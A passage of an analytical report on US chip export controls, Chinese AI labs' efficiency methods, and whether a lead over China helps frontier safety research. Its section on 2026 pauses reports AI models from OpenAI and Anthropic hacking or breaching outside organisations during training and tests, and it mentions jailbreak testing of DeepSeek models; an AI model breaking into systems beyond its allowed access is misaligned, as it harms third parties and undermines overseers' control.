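The effect also differs among Chinese developers. *Alibaba’s AI ambitions face steep challenge in US chip controls*, in The Business Times, quotes Nomura analysts who expect independent labs to suffer more than Alibaba and ByteDance, which already own many chips and have more money. The analysts name DeepSeek as a possible exception. Controls on the whole country can therefore strengthen its largest developers relative to smaller ones.

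### Money for Chinese chips

Alibaba reports T-Head's results together with its cloud business, so its accounts don't show how much it spends on chip design. By spring 2026, Alibaba had installed more than 100,000 T-Head chips in its public cloud. The next T-Head chip is due in early 2027.

The Chinese state was funding chip development well before the October 2022 export controls. Its main national fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The fund's rounds grew by 47% from 2014 to 2019 and by 69% from 2019 to 2024, so state support was already increasing before the controls and grew somewhat faster afterwards. The 2019 round came a few months after BIS added Huawei to its Entity List, so it may partly have been a response to earlier American sanctions. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export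 Controls* puts the total, including other public money, at an estimated $150 billion since 2014–15.

Some spending on data centres produced little useful compute. AI Frontiers cites media reports from 2025 that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have been idle, many of them in medium-sized data centres that were too unreliable to run AI models at scale. It suggests that the controls may have led state-owned firms to buy chips for political reasons, but calls the evidence for this weak. Alibaba doesn't seem to have the same problem. In May 2026, Wu said that its servers had no idle cards, according to DIGITIMES, a technology news site. Counting all the chips in China can therefore overstate the compute available to the labs that need it.

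### Two ways to use less compute

Chinese developers have also tried to get more out of each chip. One way is to change attention, the part of a language model that relates each token (a word or part of a word) to earlier ones. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier token, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons.

Sparse attention limits each token to a selection of earlier ones. In DeepSeek's version, a lightweight scoring step ranks the earlier tokens, and the model then makes the full comparison with only the top 2,048. For a text of 100,000 tokens, this reduces the number of full comparisons from 5 billion to about 0.2 billion. The scoring step still covers every pair, but each score takes much less computation than a full comparison. However, the model loses any information the scoring step wrongly leaves out. Chan notes that other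 Chinese labs, including Z.ai, have adopted the method.

Linear attention replaces the list of earlier tokens with a running summary. Each earlier token i has a vector kᵢ, which the model uses to judge its relevance, and a vector vᵢ, which holds its content. The current token has a vector q, which represents what it is looking for. In the simplest version, the result is

Σ (q·kᵢ) vᵢ = q · (Σ kᵢ ⊗ vᵢ),

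where kᵢ ⊗ vᵢ is a table that multiplies every entry of kᵢ by every entry of vᵢ. The sum on the right doesn't involve q, so the model can store it as one table of fixed size and update it with each new token. The work per token then stays the same however long the text becomes. Standard attention can't do this because it applies an exponential function to q·kᵢ before adding up the results.

A fixed-size table can't preserve every detail of a long text, so Moonshot uses three layers of linear attention for every layer of full attention. Both methods save the most compute on long texts, because in a short conversation most of the compute goes into other parts of the model.

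The other way to save compute is low-precision arithmetic, which uses fewer bits for each number. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 values, whereas a 4-bit number can take only 16. Developers divide a model's parameters into small groups and give each group its own scale. If the scale is 0.1, the 16 values could run from −0.8 to 0.7, and a parameter of 0.234 would round to 0.2.

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 500 at 4 bits. That reduces the number of chips with 80 gigabytes of memory needed just to hold it from 25 to seven. Rounding the parameters to fewer bits can make the model worse, and Chan mentions research that found this at very low precision. Moonshot trained its Kimi-K2-Thinking model with 4-bit numbers in mind so that running it at that precision would reduce its performance less.

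Lower precision also lets developers perform more operations per second on chips that the US rules allow. A chip just below the TPP threshold of 4,800 (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation) can perform almost 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or almost 1,200 trillion 4-bit operations if its circuits support them.

### Did scarcity cause the efficiency research?

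The basic ideas predate the 2022 export controls, so the resulting chip scarcity didn't produce them. In 2017, Google researchers described how to build large models from many "experts", only a few of which process each token. Chinese labs now use this design heavily. OpenAI researchers published a form of sparse attention in 2019, and academic researchers published linear attention in 2020.

American labs also have good reasons to save compute, and the same percentage saving is worth most to the largest users. Alibaba's capital expenditure was $18 billion in its last financial year, and Microsoft's was about $80 billion in 2025. A method that cut this spending by 1% would save Alibaba about $180 million a year and Microsoft about $800 million. American labs and chipmakers are also moving towards 4-bit arithmetic.

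Scarcity may nevertheless have made efficiency a higher priority in China. Chan argues that efficiency is more central to research there, largely out of necessity. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, research in China shifted, relative to US research, towards areas such as compressing models and running them more cheaply. They also tracked open-source software projects for language models, counting how often developers copied each one to work on it. Around major US policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the US.

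The comparison with American developers accounts for the worldwide growth in interest, but not for possible causes specific to China, such as the government's promotion of open-source software during the same period. Copying a project also isn't necessarily efficiency research. Jin and colleagues therefore describe an association and don't claim to prove that the controls caused the change.

A better test would compare Chinese labs that had different amounts of compute before a control. If scarcity drives efficiency research, labs that depended on the H20 should have shifted towards this research more than others when the US stopped sales of the chip in April 2025, and shifted back when sales resumed. Until then, the most plausible reading is that scarcity led Chinese labs to adopt known methods sooner and develop them further. This would fit the rare-earth evidence, in which manufacturers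 looked for ways to use less of an input they couldn't easily replace.

### American spending under protection

American developers haven't slowed their investment in any obvious way. In April 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in capital expenditure that year, according to Chan. After their first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware (2026) put the total at about $725 billion, 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. Not all of this is for research, because these companies also rent computing power to customers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training.

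These increases don't refute the prediction that protection reduces research. If the controls reduced American spending by 5%, it would have grown by 86% without them instead of 77%. Nobody could detect that difference during a boom in which demand for AI rose sharply, investors became willing to finance far larger projects, and American labs competed hard with one another. Alibaba's quarterly capital expenditure grew by 60% to 75% over the same year, close to the American rate, which suggests that much of the growth on both sides had a common cause.

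The controls may also raise American labs' spending while chips are scarce, because the labs can buy chips that Nvidia can't sell in China. This could happen even if weaker competition gives the labs less reason to innovate.

Researchers could isolate the effect of protection by comparing developers' research on products that customers can easily replace with a free Chinese model, such as basic customer-service software, with their research on products that Chinese labs can't supply, such as systems for the US government. If a tighter control makes protected developers relax, their research on the first group should grow more slowly afterwards than their research on the second. The test could use the April 2025 halt to H20 sales or the November 2026 rental rule.

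Labs don't publish research spending by product, and there are too few labs for a precise estimate. The test would also miss any effect that spreads across a whole company, such as a decision to delay its next general-purpose model.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Measurements from 2026 suggest that the controls haven't left Chinese labs years behind. Epoch AI put the lag of open-weight models at about four months. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so this roughly measures China's position, though it leaves out closed Chinese models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Chan similarly describes a lag of several months or more.

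A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in capability when progress is fast. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a model four months behind can complete tasks only half as long.

The lag also depends on what Chinese labs can copy. They can train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported large campaigns to distill their models. Chan doubts that distillation explains most of China's progress, because it can improve a model only so much and Chinese labs also publish real innovations. Rented and smuggled chips helped too. Because the controls had many gaps, we can't tell from the lag what stricter ones would do.

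Capability tests also don't measure whether a developer can serve its customers. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, it had to restrict access to its paid service, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand. AI Frontiers concluded from the evidence available in July 2025 that chip controls hadn't seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models but may have limited how widely Chinese firms could offer them. Tencent's statements in November 2026 suggest the opposite, that it had enough Chinese chips to run its models but was training new ones more slowly. Better domestic chips and more efficient models may explain the difference, though Tencent also has an interest in reassuring its cloud customers.

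### Did the controls slow China or speed up its self-reliance?

The best argument that the controls slowed China is based on what would have happened without them. AI Frontiers points out that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would have received its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in 2019 if the US hadn't persuaded the Netherlands to block the sale. These machines print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. With enough of them, SMIC could have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips after Taiwan's TSMC.

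The US commerce secretary told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. By comparison, China reportedly imported about a million weakened Nvidia chips legally in 2024. Huawei had also obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through a shell company. In remarks that the Hudson Institute published, David Feith estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and expects the gap to reach as much as 17 times by 2027.

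Supporters of the controls also deny that the controls caused China's drive for self-reliance. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, traces the drive to the national chip fund of 2014 and the Made in China 2025 plan. It also cites the high prices of smuggled chips as evidence that the controls create a shortage.

The strongest opposing argument is that, although China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, Chinese customers had little interest in buying from it until the controls. According to CSIS, the government pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results because foreign ones were better. The controls made foreign suppliers unreliable, which gave buyers their own reason to switch. Before the controls tightened, Chinese firms supplied about 10% to 15% of the chipmaking equipment sold in China. By 2025 their share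 had reached 35%, above the government's target of 30%.

Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese chips had almost 41% in 2025, and the research firm TrendForce projected 50% for 2026. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that larger sales of Chinese chips will lead Huawei to invest more, and recommends selling China capable American chips, though not the best ones.

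Market shares overstate China's progress, though. If Nvidia is barred from selling its chips in China, Huawei's share rises even if Huawei doesn't produce more, and some of the chips Huawei sold probably came from TSMC. Across all types of chip, Chinese producers met about 30% of domestic demand in 2025, against a government target of 70%. US controls began in October 2022, so they can't explain most of that year's 9.8% fall in China's chip output, which CSIS describes as coming after the controls.

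Much of the disagreement is about whether Chinese chipmakers lack customers or factories. A ban on Nvidia's chips helps them immediately if they lack customers, but if they lack factories, extra orders mostly raise their prices and profits until they can expand. Chan identifies advanced manufacturing capacity as the main bottleneck in the near term, which supports the view that the controls are reducing China's compute now. He also expects the controls to speed up China's chip development over the medium and long term, because the new demand gives chipmakers and their suppliers a reason to build that capacity.

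Chinese production of AI chips is already growing. Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026. If Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful, Huawei's output would match only about 94,000 to 150,000 of them. The restrictions on chipmaking equipment also limit how quickly Chinese factories can expand.

Wu expects T-Head to produce substantially more chips in 2027 or 2028. If it does, the rental rule may delay Alibaba's new models by only a year or two, but if Chinese factories can't make enough of T-Head's chips, the shortage will last longer.

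## Safety research at labs with a lead and labs short of compute

Supporters of the chip controls say the controls also make AI safer, because a country that is well ahead has time to be careful. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that democracies with a clear lead could use part of it to learn how their models work before building much more powerful ones. He thought well-enforced controls could provide a lead of one or two years. Without controls, he expected the United States and China to reach powerful AI at the same time, and their rivalry to make almost any slowdown impossible.

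Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats the argument and adds that export controls only deal with the race between countries. He would therefore leave the race between companies in democracies to common laws and industry standards. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* argues that the controls limit existential risk by keeping down the number of parties that obtain powerful AI. This argument doesn't depend on American labs slowing down, but it only works if a few well-supplied developers are less dangerous than many.

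### Competition at home

A lead over China does not give OpenAI, Anthropic or Google a lead over one another. In the three-lab contest described earlier, a control on the Chinese lab made the two American labs spend slightly more. Anthropic's draft prospectus for its stock market listing suggests how strong the competitive pressure is. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, the company tells investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the final version as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself.

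Anthropic also maintains that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*. A lab with that view could use its whole lead for capability research and still believe that this served safety well.

Other critics doubt that the lead will last. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and the chip controls were in force throughout. He is arguing against dropping safety rules to win the race, not against export controls. A percentage gap in performance doesn't convert into months of development, however, and the later estimates still put the lead at four to seven months.

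In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They warn that an American attempt to get there first could lead both sides to neglect safety. If they are right, the competitive pressure that a lead is supposed to relieve comes largely from American labs and politicians. Export controls meant to hold China back could then push it to start racing, if they raised the stakes for Beijing.

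Zvi (2025), in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, wants the United States to keep its advantage in compute, but argues that American labs could do more safety and security work without slowing down, at least at anything near current levels of that work. He expects it to help them, because people can make more use of AI they can rely on. If safety work doesn't slow labs down, they don't need a lead to do it, and a shortage of time can't be why they don't do more. One commenter on his post, Thane Ruthenis, put little weight on American labs being more careful than others and would rather have about three more years before anyone builds human-level AI.

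Amodei proposed regulation to address the domestic race, but the United States has not adopted the common framework he described. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump rejected new rules in September 2026. Later that month, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the accord sets aside no compute for safety research.

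### What the labs' own policies say about a lead

The Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how Anthropic handles dangerous capabilities. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

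A lead therefore matters under Anthropic's written policy, in the direction Amodei describes. But the policy counts American competitors too. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead of DeepSeek and one month ahead of OpenAI. A tighter control might put DeepSeek a year behind, but Anthropic would still be only one month ahead of OpenAI. The controls could satisfy the condition only if Anthropic were already well ahead of its American competitors.

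The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework says that its recommended measures protect society only if all relevant developers adopt similar ones.

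Under OpenAI's clause, export controls could help by delaying a careless release from a Chinese lab, but they wouldn't delay one from an American lab. Being ahead would also remove only one of OpenAI's reasons for doing less safety research, and the clause doesn't oblige it to do more.

Anthropic says that slowing AI development depends on coordination. In a 2026 report, it wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause development so that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend, could keep up (The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* covers the report). According to Zvi, Anthropic's prospectus makes clear that the company will accept outside evaluators even if other labs don't, but won't otherwise slow down unless the whole industry does. Neither statement indicates that a lead over China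 would be enough for Anthropic to slow down.

### Pauses and pace in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in the summer of 2026. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI found that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped training its latest models for deployment for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

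The timing suggests that the incidents prompted the pauses. No new export control had just widened the lead over China, and Chinese access to chips was if anything improving, since the first H200s arrived in August. A comfortable lead may have made the decision easier, but a two-week pause would use up only about an eighth of a four-month lead, so the labs could have paused even with a much smaller lead.

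Anthropic has also slowed some releases without waiting for a coordinated pause. According to its registration statement, which Gan cites, the company has postponed some launches and restricted early access to certain models to give its safeguards time to catch up. However, delaying a release doesn't necessarily delay research, because a lab can keep developing its next model.

In November, AP (2026) reported that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had found that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had given METR internal data and access to its staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Amodei called for a slowdown while METR was still doing its assessment. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said that many of METR's conclusions matched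 his own, although he found it hard to say how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic removed much of the detail before publication, so others can't easily check the result.

If development is twice as fast as it was a year ago, a six-month safety study now spans as much progress as a 12-month study did then. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

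A measured lead of a few months, without domestic rules, didn't make Anthropic's research slower than it had been. This is evidence against the idea that a protected lab automatically slows down. It doesn't refute Amodei's full argument, because he had in mind a lead of one or two years and wanted domestic rules as well. Anthropic might also have moved faster still if Chinese labs had been level with it.

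### How much compute goes to safety

The most detailed recent figure comes from Anthropic. About 6% of the compute it used for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. Gan adds that the figures rely on best-effort labels, since the company manages its compute as a single pool.

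The 6% is a share of research compute, so the share of all compute is smaller. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 imply that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, including research, internal use and free users. If research took 73%, safety research would have received about 4.4% of the total.

Safety research can grow a lot even if its share of spending stays constant. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026. At a constant 4.4% share, compute spending on safety would have risen from about $61 million a quarter to about $245 million. These amounts are only illustrative, because nobody has published the 2025 share. Export controls could increase safety research in this way, without making American labs any more cautious, if they let those labs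 buy chips that would otherwise go to China.

Less information is available about money and staff. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's draft filing doesn't disclose how much the company spends on safety research, but that the filing does describe this research as competing with model development for compute, money and skilled people.

OpenAI promised more than 6% in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024. Even a lab that kept such a promise could end up with a small safety share, because 20% of today's compute is only 2% of the total once that total has grown tenfold. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and other researchers asked companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

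Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its numbers to shift if labs coordinated on slowing down, but it doesn't say by how much.

### Who gives up the compute

A lab that wants to do more safety research must take the compute from customers or from capability research. Only a cut to capability research delays its models and so uses up any lead it has. Gan's paper compares the two options for a single lab over 18 months of development, the same period as in his model of racing labs.

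Gan assumes that the lab starts out using 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for serving customers. He takes the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also fitted the model's other main safety parameter to that example, so the results below follow from those judgments.

In the model, half of the usual safety learning needs no dedicated compute, for instance because the lab learns from systems already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, s. Relative to its speed at a 5% share, the lab learns at

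½ + ½ × √(s / 0.05).

Doubling the share to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Gan then imagines a regulator who lets customers lose 11.5% of the value they would have received over the period, or about two months of service.

| Policy | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75.0% | None |
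| Customers give up compute | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% | None |
| Customers give up compute, most safety work early | 50% | 25.8%, later 5% | 24.2%, later 45% | 52.1% | None |
| Capability research gives up compute | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% | 1.2 months |

Early safety work helps more because it reduces the danger from every later model. With a finer schedule, the lab starts with more than a third of its compute in safety, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 51%, assuming it would be 75% at full speed. If it would be 25% at full speed, it falls to 14%.

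The last row of the table is the best constant division of compute if customers can't use the chips that capability research frees up when it finishes. If they can use all of those chips, delaying the research hurts them more, and at this budget it is better to take the compute from customers. The choice also depends on capability research's share of compute. Above about 64%, slowing that research is better in either case. Anthropic's figure of 73% is above this level, but it includes compute for free users and internal use, so the true research share could be lower.

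Gan lets the lab fall up to 12 months behind schedule, a limit that represents a rival catching up. In his main results, no policy delays the lab by more than 5.5 months, even when customers may lose far more than 11.5%, and the policies in the table cause little or no delay. A longer lead over China would therefore not change these results. The safety share rises because the regulator can enforce it on a lab that, in the model, has no aims of its own. In practice, a lab would also have to worry about American rivals, which may be much less than 12 months behind.

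The model is less useful for a lab that is short of compute. It assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute spent on safety, so a restricted lab that spends 5% learns as quickly as a lab with more compute that spends the same share. If the amount mattered instead, and the compute-dependent half of learning grew with the square root of that amount, halving a lab's compute would slow its safety learning by about 15%. A lab that responded by ending dedicated safety work would learn at half its original speed, so how a lab allocates its remaining compute could matter more than the shortage itself.

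### Safety work in China

Chinese safety research grew while the controls were tightening. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counted about 26 Chinese papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in the year to May 2025, up from about 11. Safety research was growing elsewhere too, so the controls could have slowed its growth in China without stopping it. University researchers and state-backed institutes write many of these papers, so the count is a poor measure of what commercial labs do with scarce chips.

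Chinese labs themselves have published less about safety. Zhipu joined the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic safety commitments that December. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a detailed framework for managing severe risks. DeepSeek included safety evaluations in its September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1. But METR's 2025 list of company frameworks for severe AI risks included 12 companies, none of them Chinese.

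A shortage of compute probably isn't the main reason for that, because writing a framework takes hardly any chips and basic testing takes few. In China, for example, a technical standard of February 2024 requires developers of public chatbots to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk before they can register their services. If each answer runs to 1,000 tokens, answering them all produces two million tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about seven million times as many.

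A compute shortage would affect other kinds of safety work first. Testers may have to run many copies of an AI agent for hours to find out whether it can break into a computer network. Researchers may have to train several versions of a model to find out whether a training method makes it deceptive. A lab that can't get enough chips for its next product may put off such experiments.

No Chinese lab seems to have said publicly that it tests less because of the chip controls. Tencent warned about slower training but did not mention testing. A company would have little reason to admit to regulators and customers that it had skipped safety work.

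The registration rules limit how far a Chinese lab can cut back on safety work, because it can't launch a public chatbot without passing the required tests. By the end of 2024, regulators had registered 302 generative AI services. Most of the 31 risks the tests cover concern unlawful or politically sensitive content, discrimination, and violations of privacy or commercial rights. Passing is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could help someone build a weapon or escape its developers' control.

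Open weights let outsiders do some of the missing safety work on their own chips. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested downloaded DeepSeek models. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. We can't tell from this whether DeepSeek lacked the compute, interest or experience to build better safeguards. But outsiders can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away.

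### Losing touch with Chinese researchers

Export controls might also reduce safety research by damaging relations between American and Chinese researchers. Zilan Qian, to whom Silicon Ranch's post replies, argued that Americans harm the cause of AI safety in China when they present the controls as part of it. Some Americans had assumed that Chinese colleagues would want to help with research on export controls.

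Silicon Ranch accepts that the controls hamper cooperation, but notes that efforts to work with Chinese counterparts on safety frameworks had some success while the controls were in effect. It also expects Chinese companies and officials to take some precautions for their own reasons. To reduce the damage, it suggests banning chip sales while giving Chinese companies broad access to rented compute, monitored for dangerous uses. The rental rule of November 2026 took American policy in the opposite direction.

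US export rules don't cover published research, so labs can still share safety findings in the most common way, by publishing them. Private cooperation is harder, especially with a company on the Entity List such as Zhipu. An American lab that wanted to show Zhipu an unpublished method for detecting deception might need a licence, and its lawyers might advise against applying for one. Joint safety research could fall, as Cao and colleagues found joint patenting did after earlier companies were added to the Entity List.

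No published study appears to link a change in safety research, in either country, to the chip controls, and the data would hardly allow one. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, and its July sample predates the November rental rule, so researchers will be able to see whether the safety share at one protected lab changes afterwards. To find out how the rule affected Chinese labs, they would need similar figures from a lab such as Alibaba or DeepSeek.
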